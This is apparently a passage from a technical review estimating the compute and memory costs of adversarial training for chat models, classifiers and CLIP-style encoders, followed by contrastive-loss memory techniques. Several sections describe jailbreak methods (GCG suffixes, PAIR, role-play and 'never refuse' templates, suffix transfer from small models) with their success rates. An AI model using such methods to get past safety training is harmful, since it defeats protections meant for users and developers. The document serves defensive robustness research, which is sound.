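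The table compares the method with ordinary LAT. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that tries up to 500 random suffixes.

| Model | Trillion FLOPs per example | Peak memory | Random suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167.0 → 139.8 | not measured | 0% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.4 → 39.2 | 56.4 → 14.8 GB | 6% → 38% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.6 → 19.6 | 25.4 → 11.0 GB | 1% → 14% |

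The average saving in FLOPs is 29.6%, and memory falls by 57% to 74%. The Llama figure looks too cautious. The paper's own formula for the cost of an update is

4NT + 4ρ_r NT + 2k(1 + ρ_a)N_s T

where k is the number of attack steps, N_s is the size of the pruned copy, and ρ_r and ρ_a are the shares of the network above the corrected and attacked layers. For Llama, the formula gives 139.7 trillion FLOPs if N_s equals N, meaning that the copy is not pruned at all. With a quarter of the neurons removed, it gives about 118 trillion, a saving of 29% instead of 16%.

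Most of the memory saving probably comes from storing fewer activations. CAT trained under 1% of the weights in the same test and still needed 51 GB on Qwen, almost as much as LAT. Training an adapter on every layer requires stored activations throughout the network, while training a correction at a single layer does not.

The savings come with lower robustness. In the earlier results, GCG succeeded 15% to 33% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% for ordinary LAT. Random suffixes were even more effective than GCG on Qwen, so testing with one attack is not enough. The effects of the two changes can be separated on Pythia, where GCG's success rate was 14% with ordinary LAT, 26% with the small correction and attacks from the full model, and 33% when the attacks came from the pruned copy instead. The correction seems to account for more of the loss than the pruning, though with 100 test examples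 the seven-point increase from pruning could be noise.

Removing half of the neurons left the model with little protection, and GCG succeeded 89% of the time, close to the 97% for an undefended model. Attacks that worked on the copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did little to protect it. As with catastrophic overfitting, the usual measures would not reveal the failure, because accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%. The choice of neurons matters just as much. When the researchers removed a quarter of them at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time.

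The right amount of pruning also depends on the task. For spam detection, GCG's success rate was 26% when the attacks came from the full model, 8% when they came from a model with a quarter of its neurons removed, and 76% with half removed. A developer would need to try several pruning levels, which uses up some of the compute saved.

A simpler alternative is to cut ordinary LAT on Llama from eight attack steps to four, which by the same formulas would save 34% of the FLOPs without a pruned copy. This would save less memory than the pruned-copy method, and its effect on robustness would need testing. The pruned-copy method is most useful when memory is the limit, but the evidence for it so far covers only classifiers, and mostly attacks that add a suffix.

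### Training an attacker alongside the model

Another option is to train a second model to write the attacks, so that what it learns in one round carries over to the next. *SecPO* describes this as almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, report doing it for a 7-billion-parameter model in 48 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the *SecPO* run took.

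Their system, MACE, starts with two copies of the same model, an attacker and a defender, and trains a low-rank adapter for each. In every round, the attacker explores a tree of rewritten requests. Each branch applies one of eight kinds of rewriting, such as role-play, ambiguous wording or emotional pressure, and a path can combine up to eight rewrites. The search picks the branch with the highest value of

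Q + P × √(total visits) / (visits to this branch + 1)

where Q is the branch's average reward so far and P is a quick estimate of its promise. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. GPT-4 scores the defender's answers for harmfulness and responsibility, and checks that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing.

Reinforcement learning then updates both models. Rare successes and long paths get more weight. The weight is 1 − S/(N × L), where S/N is the share of attempts that succeeded and L is the path length. An attack that works half the time after one rewrite gets a weight of 0.5, and one that works a tenth of the time after four rewrites gets 0.975. The training data also includes attacks that still work after the defender's latest update, which is a limited form of attack reuse.

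Each round of MACE takes 1.5 hours on eight Nvidia H800s, so a full run of four rounds costs $96 at $2 per GPU-hour. As with *SecPO*, the outside model could cost more than the GPUs. The search may test up to 50 rewrites for each of 1,332 training requests per round, or about 266,000 over the full run. If GPT-4 scored each rewrite once at a cent per call, that would cost about $2,700. The GPU bill is low partly because the dataset is small. MACE used about 130 GPU-seconds per training example, compared with 54 in the *SecPO* run.

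Across four models and three attacks (GCG, PAIR and TAP), the average success rate fell from 65.1% without a defence to 8.8%, compared with 11.9% for the best competing method and 22.4% for CAT. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, far less than with CAT or MixAT in the earlier tests. However, two of the three models in this comparison already refused about half or more of these requests before training.

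The success rate averages the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o judges harmful, so the figures aren't comparable with those in *MIXAT*. Li and Song also don't report how often at least one attack succeeds. The final attacker had a success rate of 17.5% against the final defender, about twice the average for the three standard attacks.

Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, so a developer with a small budget could stop there and use about 24 GPU-hours.

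## Comparing adversarial training with pretraining

A developer can run adversarial training as a short stage on a finished model, or attack the training examples throughout pretraining. A short stage usually takes well under 1% of the pretraining compute, while attacking every example multiplies the compute for the entire pretraining run. For the 8-billion-parameter baseline of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, a ten-step attack on every token would raise the total to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from $2.9 million to about $22 million.

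### A short stage after pretraining

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic data on how a short stage of adversarial training scales with model size. The researchers used two families of open language models: Pythia, whose members all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the stronger Qwen2.5. They turned most of the models into classifiers that choose between two labels. The six tasks were detecting spam, rating film reviews, picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, checking a password and comparing the lengths of two words. Even the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, could do most of these tasks, so the researchers could compare it with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

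All three of their attacks add a suffix to the input: GCG, BEAST and a baseline that tries random tokens.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

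Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more FLOPs in total, because each pass through a larger model requires more computation.

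Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data to measure how quickly the total grows. Canale preregistered the method and decision rule before looking at the results. For eight models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale added up the compute for searching and training until GCG's success rate on the spam task fell to 10% or less. The rate also had to stay there at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary emails had to remain within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

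Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining compute grows in direct proportion to the parameter count N. Adversarial training compute as a share of pretraining compute therefore falls as N^0.60 / N = N^−0.40. The table gives Canale's shares, with FLOPs estimated using the 6NT rule, where T is the number of training tokens.

| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters | Change |
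|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs | 4.7 × 10^21 FLOPs | × 340 |
| Adversarial training to the 10% target | 4 × 10^16 FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs | × 34 |
| Adversarial training as a share of pretraining | 0.3% | 0.03% | ÷ 10 |

This agrees with the finding that larger models need fewer examples but more compute. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, so the largest model needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest. Each example took about 340 times as much compute, which implies that total compute rose by a factor of about 28 (340 / 12), close to the increase in the table. The compute needed for adversarial training grows with model size, but more slowly than the compute needed for pretraining.

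The exponent stayed below 1 when Canale changed the target to 5% (0.58) or 20% (0.47). It was also below 1 on three other tasks (0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths), but the result for word lengths was too uncertain to pass the preregistered test.

The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues wanted to spend similar compute on every model, so they gave the smallest up to 60 rounds and the largest five. The attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over those rounds, so the small models spent many rounds training against weak attacks. This probably inflated their compute and made the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the exponent for those alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. There is also weak evidence (p = 0.06) that the exponent rises with size. If it does, extrapolating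 to larger models would underestimate the compute they need.

The result also covers only classifiers and one family of attacks, with GCG used for both training and testing. When the models were trained against random suffixes instead, none reached the 10% target against GCG. The lowest attack success rates were 15% to 35%, so there was no exponent to estimate.

### The share for an 8-billion-parameter chat model

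The *SecPO* run on Llama 3.1 8B provides a more modern example. It took 288 GPU-hours on H200s, each of which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the GPUs averaged 40% of that rate, the total is:

288 × 3,600 × 0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) = 4.1 × 10^20 FLOPs

(4.1 × 10^20) / (7.2 × 10^23) = 0.06% of pretraining

The assumed 40% utilization is probably too high, since the run spent most of its time generating text, which tends to leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Even at 100% utilization, the share would be only 0.14%. Dividing GPU-hours instead gives 0.02%. This is lower because Meta's pretraining run, which took 1.46 million GPU-hours, averaged about 14% of peak by the 6NT rule.

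These figures exclude the outside Gemini models, which handled about 9 million requests. If each request used 1,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, the requests would add 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.02% of pretraining compute. A model ten times larger would add 0.2%, more than three times the GPUs' share, so the outside models could account for most of the compute used in adversarial training.

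The table puts this run beside the earlier estimates for fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens.

| Adversarial stage | FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step continuous attack on every example | 3.8 × 10^18 | 0.0005% |
| Five GCG steps on every example | 4.1 × 10^20 | 0.06% |
| *SecPO*, without the outside models | 4.1 × 10^20 | 0.06% |
| Complete GCG attack on every example | 4.0 × 10^22 | 5.6% |

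Adversarial training takes a noticeable share of the pretraining compute only when it runs a complete text search for every example. Reusing attacks takes even less compute. The 56 GPU-hours for Qwen3.6-27B come to about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs at the same 40% utilization. If that model was also pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, this would be 0.003% of its pretraining compute.

The 0.06% is close to the 0.03% for the largest Pythia model only by coincidence. Extending the N^0.60 trend to 8 billion parameters predicts about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. The *SecPO* run, which had a harder goal than protecting a spam filter from suffixes, used about 150 times as much. Its share of pretraining compute stayed small because Llama 3.1 trained on 50 times as many tokens as Pythia, so its pretraining also used much more compute. The share therefore depends as much on how long the developer pretrained the model as on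 the adversarial stage.

### Adversarial examples throughout pretraining

The large published experiments with adversarial pretraining use images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much robustness improves with extra compute on CIFAR-10. With their ten-step attack, each update takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The compute rule gives nearly the same figure, (40 + 12) / 6 = 8.7, where the 12 accounts for training on both the original and the altered image.

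They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted the loss to a formula of the kind used to plan language-model pretraining:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

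According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and its accuracy under attack was about a percentage point higher. Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with an earlier record of 71.1%. Training it took over 10^21 FLOPs, enough to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter language model on about 170 billion tokens.

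More compute would raise accuracy on the attacked images only slowly. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, which is roughly human accuracy on these images, and reaching that level would take about 10^30 FLOPs. This is 1.4 million times the compute for the 8-billion-parameter baseline, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s. The exact figure is unreliable because the estimate extends the curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, but it is still strong evidence that scaling up this method will not solve the problem.

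Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images on which the best network had failed. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. In 727 of these images, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like a different object, and no amount of training compute can fix such errors. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%.

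Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, found a much less expensive way to train large networks. Their method, AdvXL, trains on small images with weak attacks for most of the run and saves large images and stronger attacks for the end. The largest network, with 1 billion parameters, trained in three stages on ImageNet and a much larger set of web images with captions:

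1. 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, with a two-step attack.
2. 38.4 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.
3. 6.4 million images at 336 × 336 pixels, with a three-step attack.

The web dataset holds about 1.3 billion images, so the total number of images includes repeats. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%.

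In tests on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut compute by three-quarters and lowered accuracy under attack by only two points. Accuracy was 52.5% whether that stage used a one-step or a three-step attack. Without the short final stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%. Larger networks needed more data to be worthwhile. Moving up one size gained 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points on a dataset ten times larger.

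Wang and colleagues report 6.3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the full run, 12 times the compute of the previous best, and estimate that it would have taken about 20 times more without their shortcuts. Their figure matches a count of one operation per parameter for each pass, with nothing for the backward passes, so it is too low to compare with the language-model figures. The network divides an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and treats each one as a token, which makes 36 tokens for an image of 84 × 84. By the (4k + 6)NT rule, the first stage takes:

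14 × 10^9 × (5.12 × 10^9 × 36) = 2.6 × 10^21 FLOPs

The other two stages bring the total to about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 0.4% of the compute for the 8-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary training on the same images would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Adversarial pretraining therefore used about 2.4 times as much compute as ordinary pretraining, far below the factor of 7.7 for a ten-step attack on every example.

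If a two-step attack were enough for most of a language model's pretraining, the baseline run would cost about $6.8 million instead of $2.9 million. None of these experiments tested whether it would be enough, and text models may need stronger attacks.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extended the approach to an image-text model, using a similar schedule of rising resolution. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared the chat model built on it with two alternatives. Under attack, the average score on four captioning and question-answering tests was 1.0 without adversarial training, 20.1 after a short adversarial stage for the image encoder, and 61.5 with adversarial pretraining. This suggests that a short stage can't fully replace adversarial pretraining, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The pretrained version also trained against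 image changes four times as large and had adversarial training while learning to follow instructions.

McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning for longer before answering made a model more robust to attacked images only if it already had some robustness. A 20-billion-parameter model gained little from longer reasoning until they gave its image encoder a short stage of adversarial training. Adversarial training can therefore also make later use of compute at inference more effective.

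Adversarial pretraining would also be easier to justify if many developers could share one robust model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) suggests that a developer could recover the cost by licensing the model. The paper proves for a simplified setting that an adversarially pretrained model stays robust on new classification tasks when its prompt contains only ordinary examples. In the same setting, an ordinarily pretrained model can't reach the best possible robustness even with unlimited data. The proof covers transformers with linear attention that classify points from overlapping Gaussian clusters, so such a model is possible in principle, but a chat model might not behave the same way.

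### Attack compute against defence compute

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute it takes to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line:

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

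If the slope s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attack success rate rises when both sides double their compute.

With the same amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues say that if this trend continues at larger sizes, an attack could eventually take more compute than the defence, but their data don't reach that point.

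The defender also spends compute on training only once, while the attacker spends it on every input. In one test on Pythia, GCG attacks that each used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. Adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute reduced the success rate to under 10%. The defence therefore used as much compute as ten attacks, which is worthwhile for a model that faces thousands of them.

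Training with continuous attacks instead of GCG, which these experiments used, could improve the defender's position further. If this cut defence compute by a constant factor, such as the 5 to 20 estimated earlier, the line would shift in the defender's favour but keep its slope, so an attacker whose budget kept growing as fast as the defender's would still catch up.

An attacker can also change the attack instead of competing with the defender on compute. Models trained against GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST suffixes. When GCG placed its text 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones lost more. When GCG placed the text at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness, although this attack takes more compute.

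In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute, in FLOPs, used by three attacks on chat models. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which inserts the harmful request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play or an instruction never to refuse. The table shows the average compute per request that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 with ordinary safety training. The last column gives the success rate after ten attempts against the smallest and largest models.

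| Attack | 0.5B, trillion FLOPs | 3B, trillion FLOPs | 7B, trillion FLOPs | Increase | Success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | × 20 | 99% → 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | × 2.5 | 99% → 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | × 2.8 | 99% → 94% |

Larger models were better protected against GCG than against PAIR and the templates, which need less compute, but the FLOPs exaggerate the difference. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool. For PAIR and the templates, the count includes a judge model whose size stays the same, which keeps the increase small. The success rates are better evidence of resistance, and they also show that larger models were better protected against GCG. An attacker facing the 7-billion-parameter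 model would use templates. Even the GCG figure amounts to about three seconds of GPU time per request at the throughput of Meta's pretraining run.

Attackers can also run the search on a small model and try the result on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. More searching did not raise the rate much, so this saves the attacker compute but still fails on most requests.

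Safety training can reduce the compute that some attacks need. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the compute PAIR needed from 31 to 45 trillion FLOPs. But GCG, which never reached a 50% success rate against the original model within ten steps, reached it against the safer version with 189 trillion FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like GCG's suffixes.

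Later training can also weaken earlier protection. Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, has a published version from each stage of its fine-tuning. After the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, neither GCG nor PAIR succeeded on half of the requests within ten attempts. After two more stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, both attacks did, and the template attack needed half as much compute. A developer who adds an adversarial stage before other fine-tuning should repeat the attack tests on the final model.

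## Fitting contrastive training into memory, and using it for robustness

Contrastive training usually reaches a memory limit before a compute limit, because its loss compares every item in a batch with every other item. Developers can get around the memory limit in several ways, some of which leave the result of training unchanged. If they also add an inner attack to make the model robust, compute becomes the larger problem.

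### The softmax contrastive loss

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. For a batch of B photographs with captions, the loss for photograph i is

loss_i = −log( exp(t × s_ii) / Σ_j exp(t × s_ij) )

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors for photograph i and caption j, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The scale t is learned, and the sum runs over all B captions. The full loss includes the average of this term over the photographs and the average of the corresponding term over the captions, for which the model has to match each caption to its photograph.

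Suppose a batch has four pairs and t is 10. The table shows the calculation for a photograph of a dog.

| Caption | Similarity | exp(10 × similarity) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" (its own) | 0.3 | 20.1 | 64% |
| "a wolf in the snow" | 0.2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| "a red car" | 0.1 | 2.7 | 9% |
| "a bowl of soup" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3% |

The loss is −log 0.64, or 0.44. It would be 1.39 if all four captions were equally similar to the photograph, and it approaches zero as the right caption's share approaches 100%. Training pushes each wrong caption away from the photograph in proportion to its share, so the wolf caption has over seven times the effect of the soup caption. A hard negative is a wrong match that is easy to confuse with the right one.

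The loss compares each photograph with every caption in the batch, and all but its own caption count as wrong answers. With four pairs, the encoders process eight items and the loss uses 16 comparisons, while with 32,768 pairs they process 65,536 items and it uses 1.07 billion. For ViT-L/14, the largest standard version of CLIP, computing the similarities and their gradients for the larger batch takes about 5 × 10^12 FLOPs, or 0.03% of what the encoders need.

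### Two separate memory problems

The similarities form a B × B table, where B is the batch size. At 4 bytes per number, the table takes 4.3 GB for a batch of 32,768 and 275 GB for 262,144. A plain implementation needs more, because it also stores normalised values and gradients. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Memory Barrier*, measured 16.7 GB for a batch of 32,768, nearly four times the size of the table. Every GPU holds the whole table in this version, so adding GPUs doesn't reduce the memory each one needs for it.

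At first, the encoders' activations take up more memory than the table. By the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues, one pair needs about 240 MB in ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has 24 layers of width 1,024 and reads 257 tokens per image. A batch of 32,768 pairs therefore needs 7.8 TB, or nearly 1 TB on each of eight GPUs. The table becomes the limit only after the developer has reduced the memory used by the activations. When Cheng and colleagues did so for a smaller CLIP model with a batch of about 65,000, the model took up 5 GB and the loss 66 GB.

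### Gradient caching

Ordinary gradient accumulation would solve the activation problem but change the loss, as *NeoMME* (2026) explains. If a developer splits 32,768 pairs into 256 independent groups of 128, each photograph meets 127 wrong captions instead of 32,767. Gradient caching, often called GradCache, keeps all the comparisons:

1. Split the batch into groups that fit in memory.
2. Run each group forward and keep only the final vectors, discarding the activations.
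3. Compute the loss over all the vectors in the batch, and store its gradient for each vector.
4. Run each group forward again, this time keeping the activations, and continue the backward pass from the stored gradients.
5. Add up the weight gradients from all the groups and update the model once.

Gradient caching gives the same result as one large batch, apart from rounding, as long as random operations repeat exactly in the second forward pass. The second pass raises the arithmetic to 8NT, as in activation recomputation. *PyLate* (2025), a software library for training search models, combines gradient caching with sharing vectors between GPUs to reach batches of 16,000 to 32,000.

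In some models, the second pass can also be used to compute another loss. *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval* (2026) trains a model on both next-token prediction and the contrastive loss. The prediction loss needs a full forward and backward pass anyway, so the two losses share the second pass.

### The pairwise sigmoid loss

Gradient caching doesn't shrink the similarity table. One way to do that is to replace the softmax with a loss that treats each comparison as a separate yes-or-no question, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) did in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Their method, SigLIP, minimises

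(1/B) Σ_i Σ_j log( 1 + exp(−z_ij × (t × s_ij + b)) )

where z_ij is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other. The learned bias b starts at −10 because nearly all pairs don't match. Without it, 32,767 wrong captions with a similarity of 0 would add about 22,700 to the loss for one photograph at the start of training and swamp the one right answer. In a short test, the bias raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62% to 63%.

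The sigmoid loss is a plain sum, unlike the softmax, which needs a total over the whole row. A chip can therefore compute one block of the loss, add the result to a running total and discard the block. Each chip compares its own images with its own captions, then receives another chip's captions and repeats until it has compared its images with every caption. With a batch of 32,768 on 32 chips, the largest block is 1,024 × 1,024, which takes 4.2 MB instead of the 4.3 GB needed for the full matrix.

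This method calculates the sigmoid loss exactly, but because that loss differs from the softmax loss, the trained model will differ too. Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss worked clearly better than the softmax with batches below 16,000 and about as well with larger ones. The method adds no encoder passes, and sending captions between chips is usually faster than collecting them all on every chip. On four of Google's TPU v4 chips, a batch of 4,096 fitted in memory with the sigmoid loss, compared with 2,048 with the softmax.

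### Tiled computation

Cheng and colleagues showed that the softmax loss can be computed in blocks too. They rewrite it as

loss_i = −x_ii + log Σ_j exp(x_ij)

where x_ij is the scaled similarity, t × s_ij. Their method, Inf-CL, computes the logarithm for one block of captions at a time and merges each result, l′, into a running value, l:

l ← l + log(1 + exp(l′ − l))

For the dog photograph, the first two captions give log(20.1 + 7.4) = 3.31 and the last two give log(2.7 + 1.0) = 1.31. Merging them gives 3.31 + log(1 + e^−2) = 3.44. Subtracting the matching caption's 3 leaves 0.44, as before. For the backward pass, the method stores only the final l for each row and recomputes the blocks.

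The table gives the memory used by the loss on each of eight 80 GB GPUs, with the peak memory of the whole run in brackets. The middle column is for OpenCLIP, a widely used open version of CLIP, which gives each GPU only its own rows of the similarity table. All three methods use gradient caching.

| Batch size | Plain softmax | Rows split across GPUs | Tiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 16.7 GB (46.4) | 2.3 GB (44.0) | 0.18 GB (44.2) |
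| 64k | 66.1 GB (77.9) | 8.6 GB (46.4) | 0.36 GB (46.6) |
| 128k | does not fit | 33.6 GB (51.2) | 0.72 GB (51.5) |
| 256k | does not fit | does not fit | 1.45 GB (61.1) |

Cheng and colleagues report a 78-fold reduction in memory at a batch of 256k on eight GPUs and a 281-fold reduction at 1,024k on 128 GPUs. Both figures use baselines estimated from a fitted curve, because the baseline runs would not fit on the GPUs. The baseline for the 78-fold figure is probably OpenCLIP, whose 33.6 GB at 128k would grow to about 135 GB at 256k. That is 93 times as much as tiling needs, while the plain softmax would need over 700 times as much as tiling.

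These reductions apply only to the memory used for the loss. At a batch size of 128k, tiling uses 47 times less memory for the loss than OpenCLIP does, but it doesn't lower peak memory. With gradient caching, the loss calculation and the encoder passes happen at different times, so the peak depends on whichever needs more memory, plus the input data. Tiling lowers the peak only when the loss would otherwise need more memory than the encoders. Beyond that point, the images themselves fill the GPU, and Cheng and colleagues moved them to CPU memory to reach a batch size of 4 million on eight GPUs.

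Tiling added little time. One pass over 280 million pairs took about 59 hours on the eight GPUs at every batch size, almost the same as the earlier methods took. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the batch size, as *CIALLO* (2026) notes of a similar method for training robots, but the comparisons are a tiny part of the total work.

*NeoMME* applies the idea to a search model that keeps one vector per token instead of one per document. A single scanned page can produce 4,162 vectors, so the table of similarities is far larger. At 4,096 document tokens, an exact blockwise calculation cut scoring's peak memory from 672 MB to 193 MB and made its backward pass three times faster. Overall training was no faster, again because scoring takes so little of the time.

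| Method | Memory it reduces | Same loss as plain softmax | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation | Activations | No, fewer comparisons | Very small |
| Gradient caching | Activations | Yes | A third more arithmetic |
| Splitting rows across GPUs | Similarity table | Yes | Very small |
| Pairwise sigmoid loss | Similarity table | No, a different loss | None or slightly faster |
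| Tiled softmax | Similarity table | Yes | Very small |

### Whether larger batches still help

A larger batch is more likely to contain hard negatives. Zhai and colleagues tested how much these matter by removing most of the wrong captions from each batch. Keeping only the hardest ones almost preserved the model's quality, removing captions at random made it worse, and keeping only the easiest ones didn't work at all.

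Small batches also distort the arrangement of the vectors. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that every non-matching pair has the same similarity, −1/(n − 1), in an ideal solution for n pairs in one batch. If the developer divides the data into fixed smaller batches, the similarities become uneven, and the loss pushes items in the same batch too far apart, with a stronger effect in smaller batches.

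However, the benefit levels off. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for a multilingual SigLIP model and for a softmax model from Cheng and colleagues. It also shows how often the SigLIP model retrieved the right image for a caption in 36 languages. The two models differ in too many ways to compare.

| Batch size | SigLIP, ImageNet | SigLIP, retrieval | Softmax, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 71.6% | 34.8% | – |
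| 32k | 73.2% | 34.9% | – |
| 64k | 73.2% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| 128k | 73.2% | 33.6% | – |
| 240k or 256k | 73.1% | 32.7% | 75.1% |
| 1,024k | – | – | 73.6% |

The batch size itself may not have caused the drop at 1,024k. Cheng and colleagues made eight passes over the data at every size and didn't adjust the learning rate, so the model got about 34,000 updates at 64k but only 2,100 at 1,024k. They found that the best batch size grew with the dataset, from 32k for 12 million pairs to 256k for their largest. With the softmax, Zhai and colleagues got their best results at 98k.

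A batch of 32k is therefore a sensible default for image-text training. At that size, splitting the rows across eight GPUs already reduces the memory used by the loss to 2.3 GB, so tiling makes no practical difference. Tiling is useful for developers with very large datasets or only one or two GPUs.

### Compute compared with pretraining

Image-text models such as CLIP are pretrained contrastively. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, each seen 32 times. By the 6NT rule, this takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPs for ViT-L/14, or 0.9% of the compute for the baseline 8-billion-parameter language model. The share is small because ViT-L/14 CLIP is a much smaller model and each pair has only a few hundred tokens.

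Later runs needed far less hardware time. Zhai and colleagues trained a smaller SigLIP model to 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet in two days on 32 TPU v4 chips, or 64 chip-days. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $3,100. They cite about 2,500 chip-days for a CLIP model with 72.6% accuracy, 39 times as many, but part of the difference is due to that model's older TPU v3 chips. Training only the text encoder, starting from a finished image encoder, gave 84.5% accuracy after two days on four chips, not counting the compute used to train the image encoder.

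Developers also use a short contrastive stage to turn a language model into an embedding model, which produces one vector per text for use in search. The training pairs might be questions and the documents that answer them. Suppose a developer trains the 8-billion-parameter model on a million pairs with 512 tokens each, using gradient caching:

8 × (8 × 10^9) × (5.12 × 10^8) = 3.3 × 10^19 FLOPs

This is 0.005% of pretraining compute, or about 67 GPU-hours and $134 at the rates assumed earlier. A low-rank adapter reduces the arithmetic from 8NT to 6NT and the cost to about $100. Adding one hard negative to each pair would increase either cost by about half. The stage would need about 220 million pairs to reach 1% of pretraining compute.

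The memory problem is also different here, because with 1,024 pairs in a batch, the activations take 2.3 TB and the similarity table takes only 4 MB. Tiling and the sigmoid loss would save almost nothing. Gradient caching in groups of four pairs reduces the activations to 9 GB, so the adapter run fits on one 80 GB GPU. For this reason, *AFMRL* (2026) uses gradient caching to train a language model, which also takes images as input, to represent products in online shops.

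### Making CLIP robust by fine-tuning

Tiny changes to an image can make CLIP misclassify it, and many chat models use CLIP's image encoder to process images. The usual defence is to briefly fine-tune the pretrained encoder on adversarial images. TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, alters ImageNet photographs so that CLIP chooses the wrong category, then trains CLIP to choose the right one. Its loss is a softmax over the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so it doesn't need a matrix of similarities between all the images and texts in a batch.

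Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that TeCoA fits the encoder to those 1,000 names at the expense of everything else it knows. Their alternative, FARE, doesn't use labels or text. It keeps the vector of the altered image close to the vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one:

min over φ of max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_0(x)‖²

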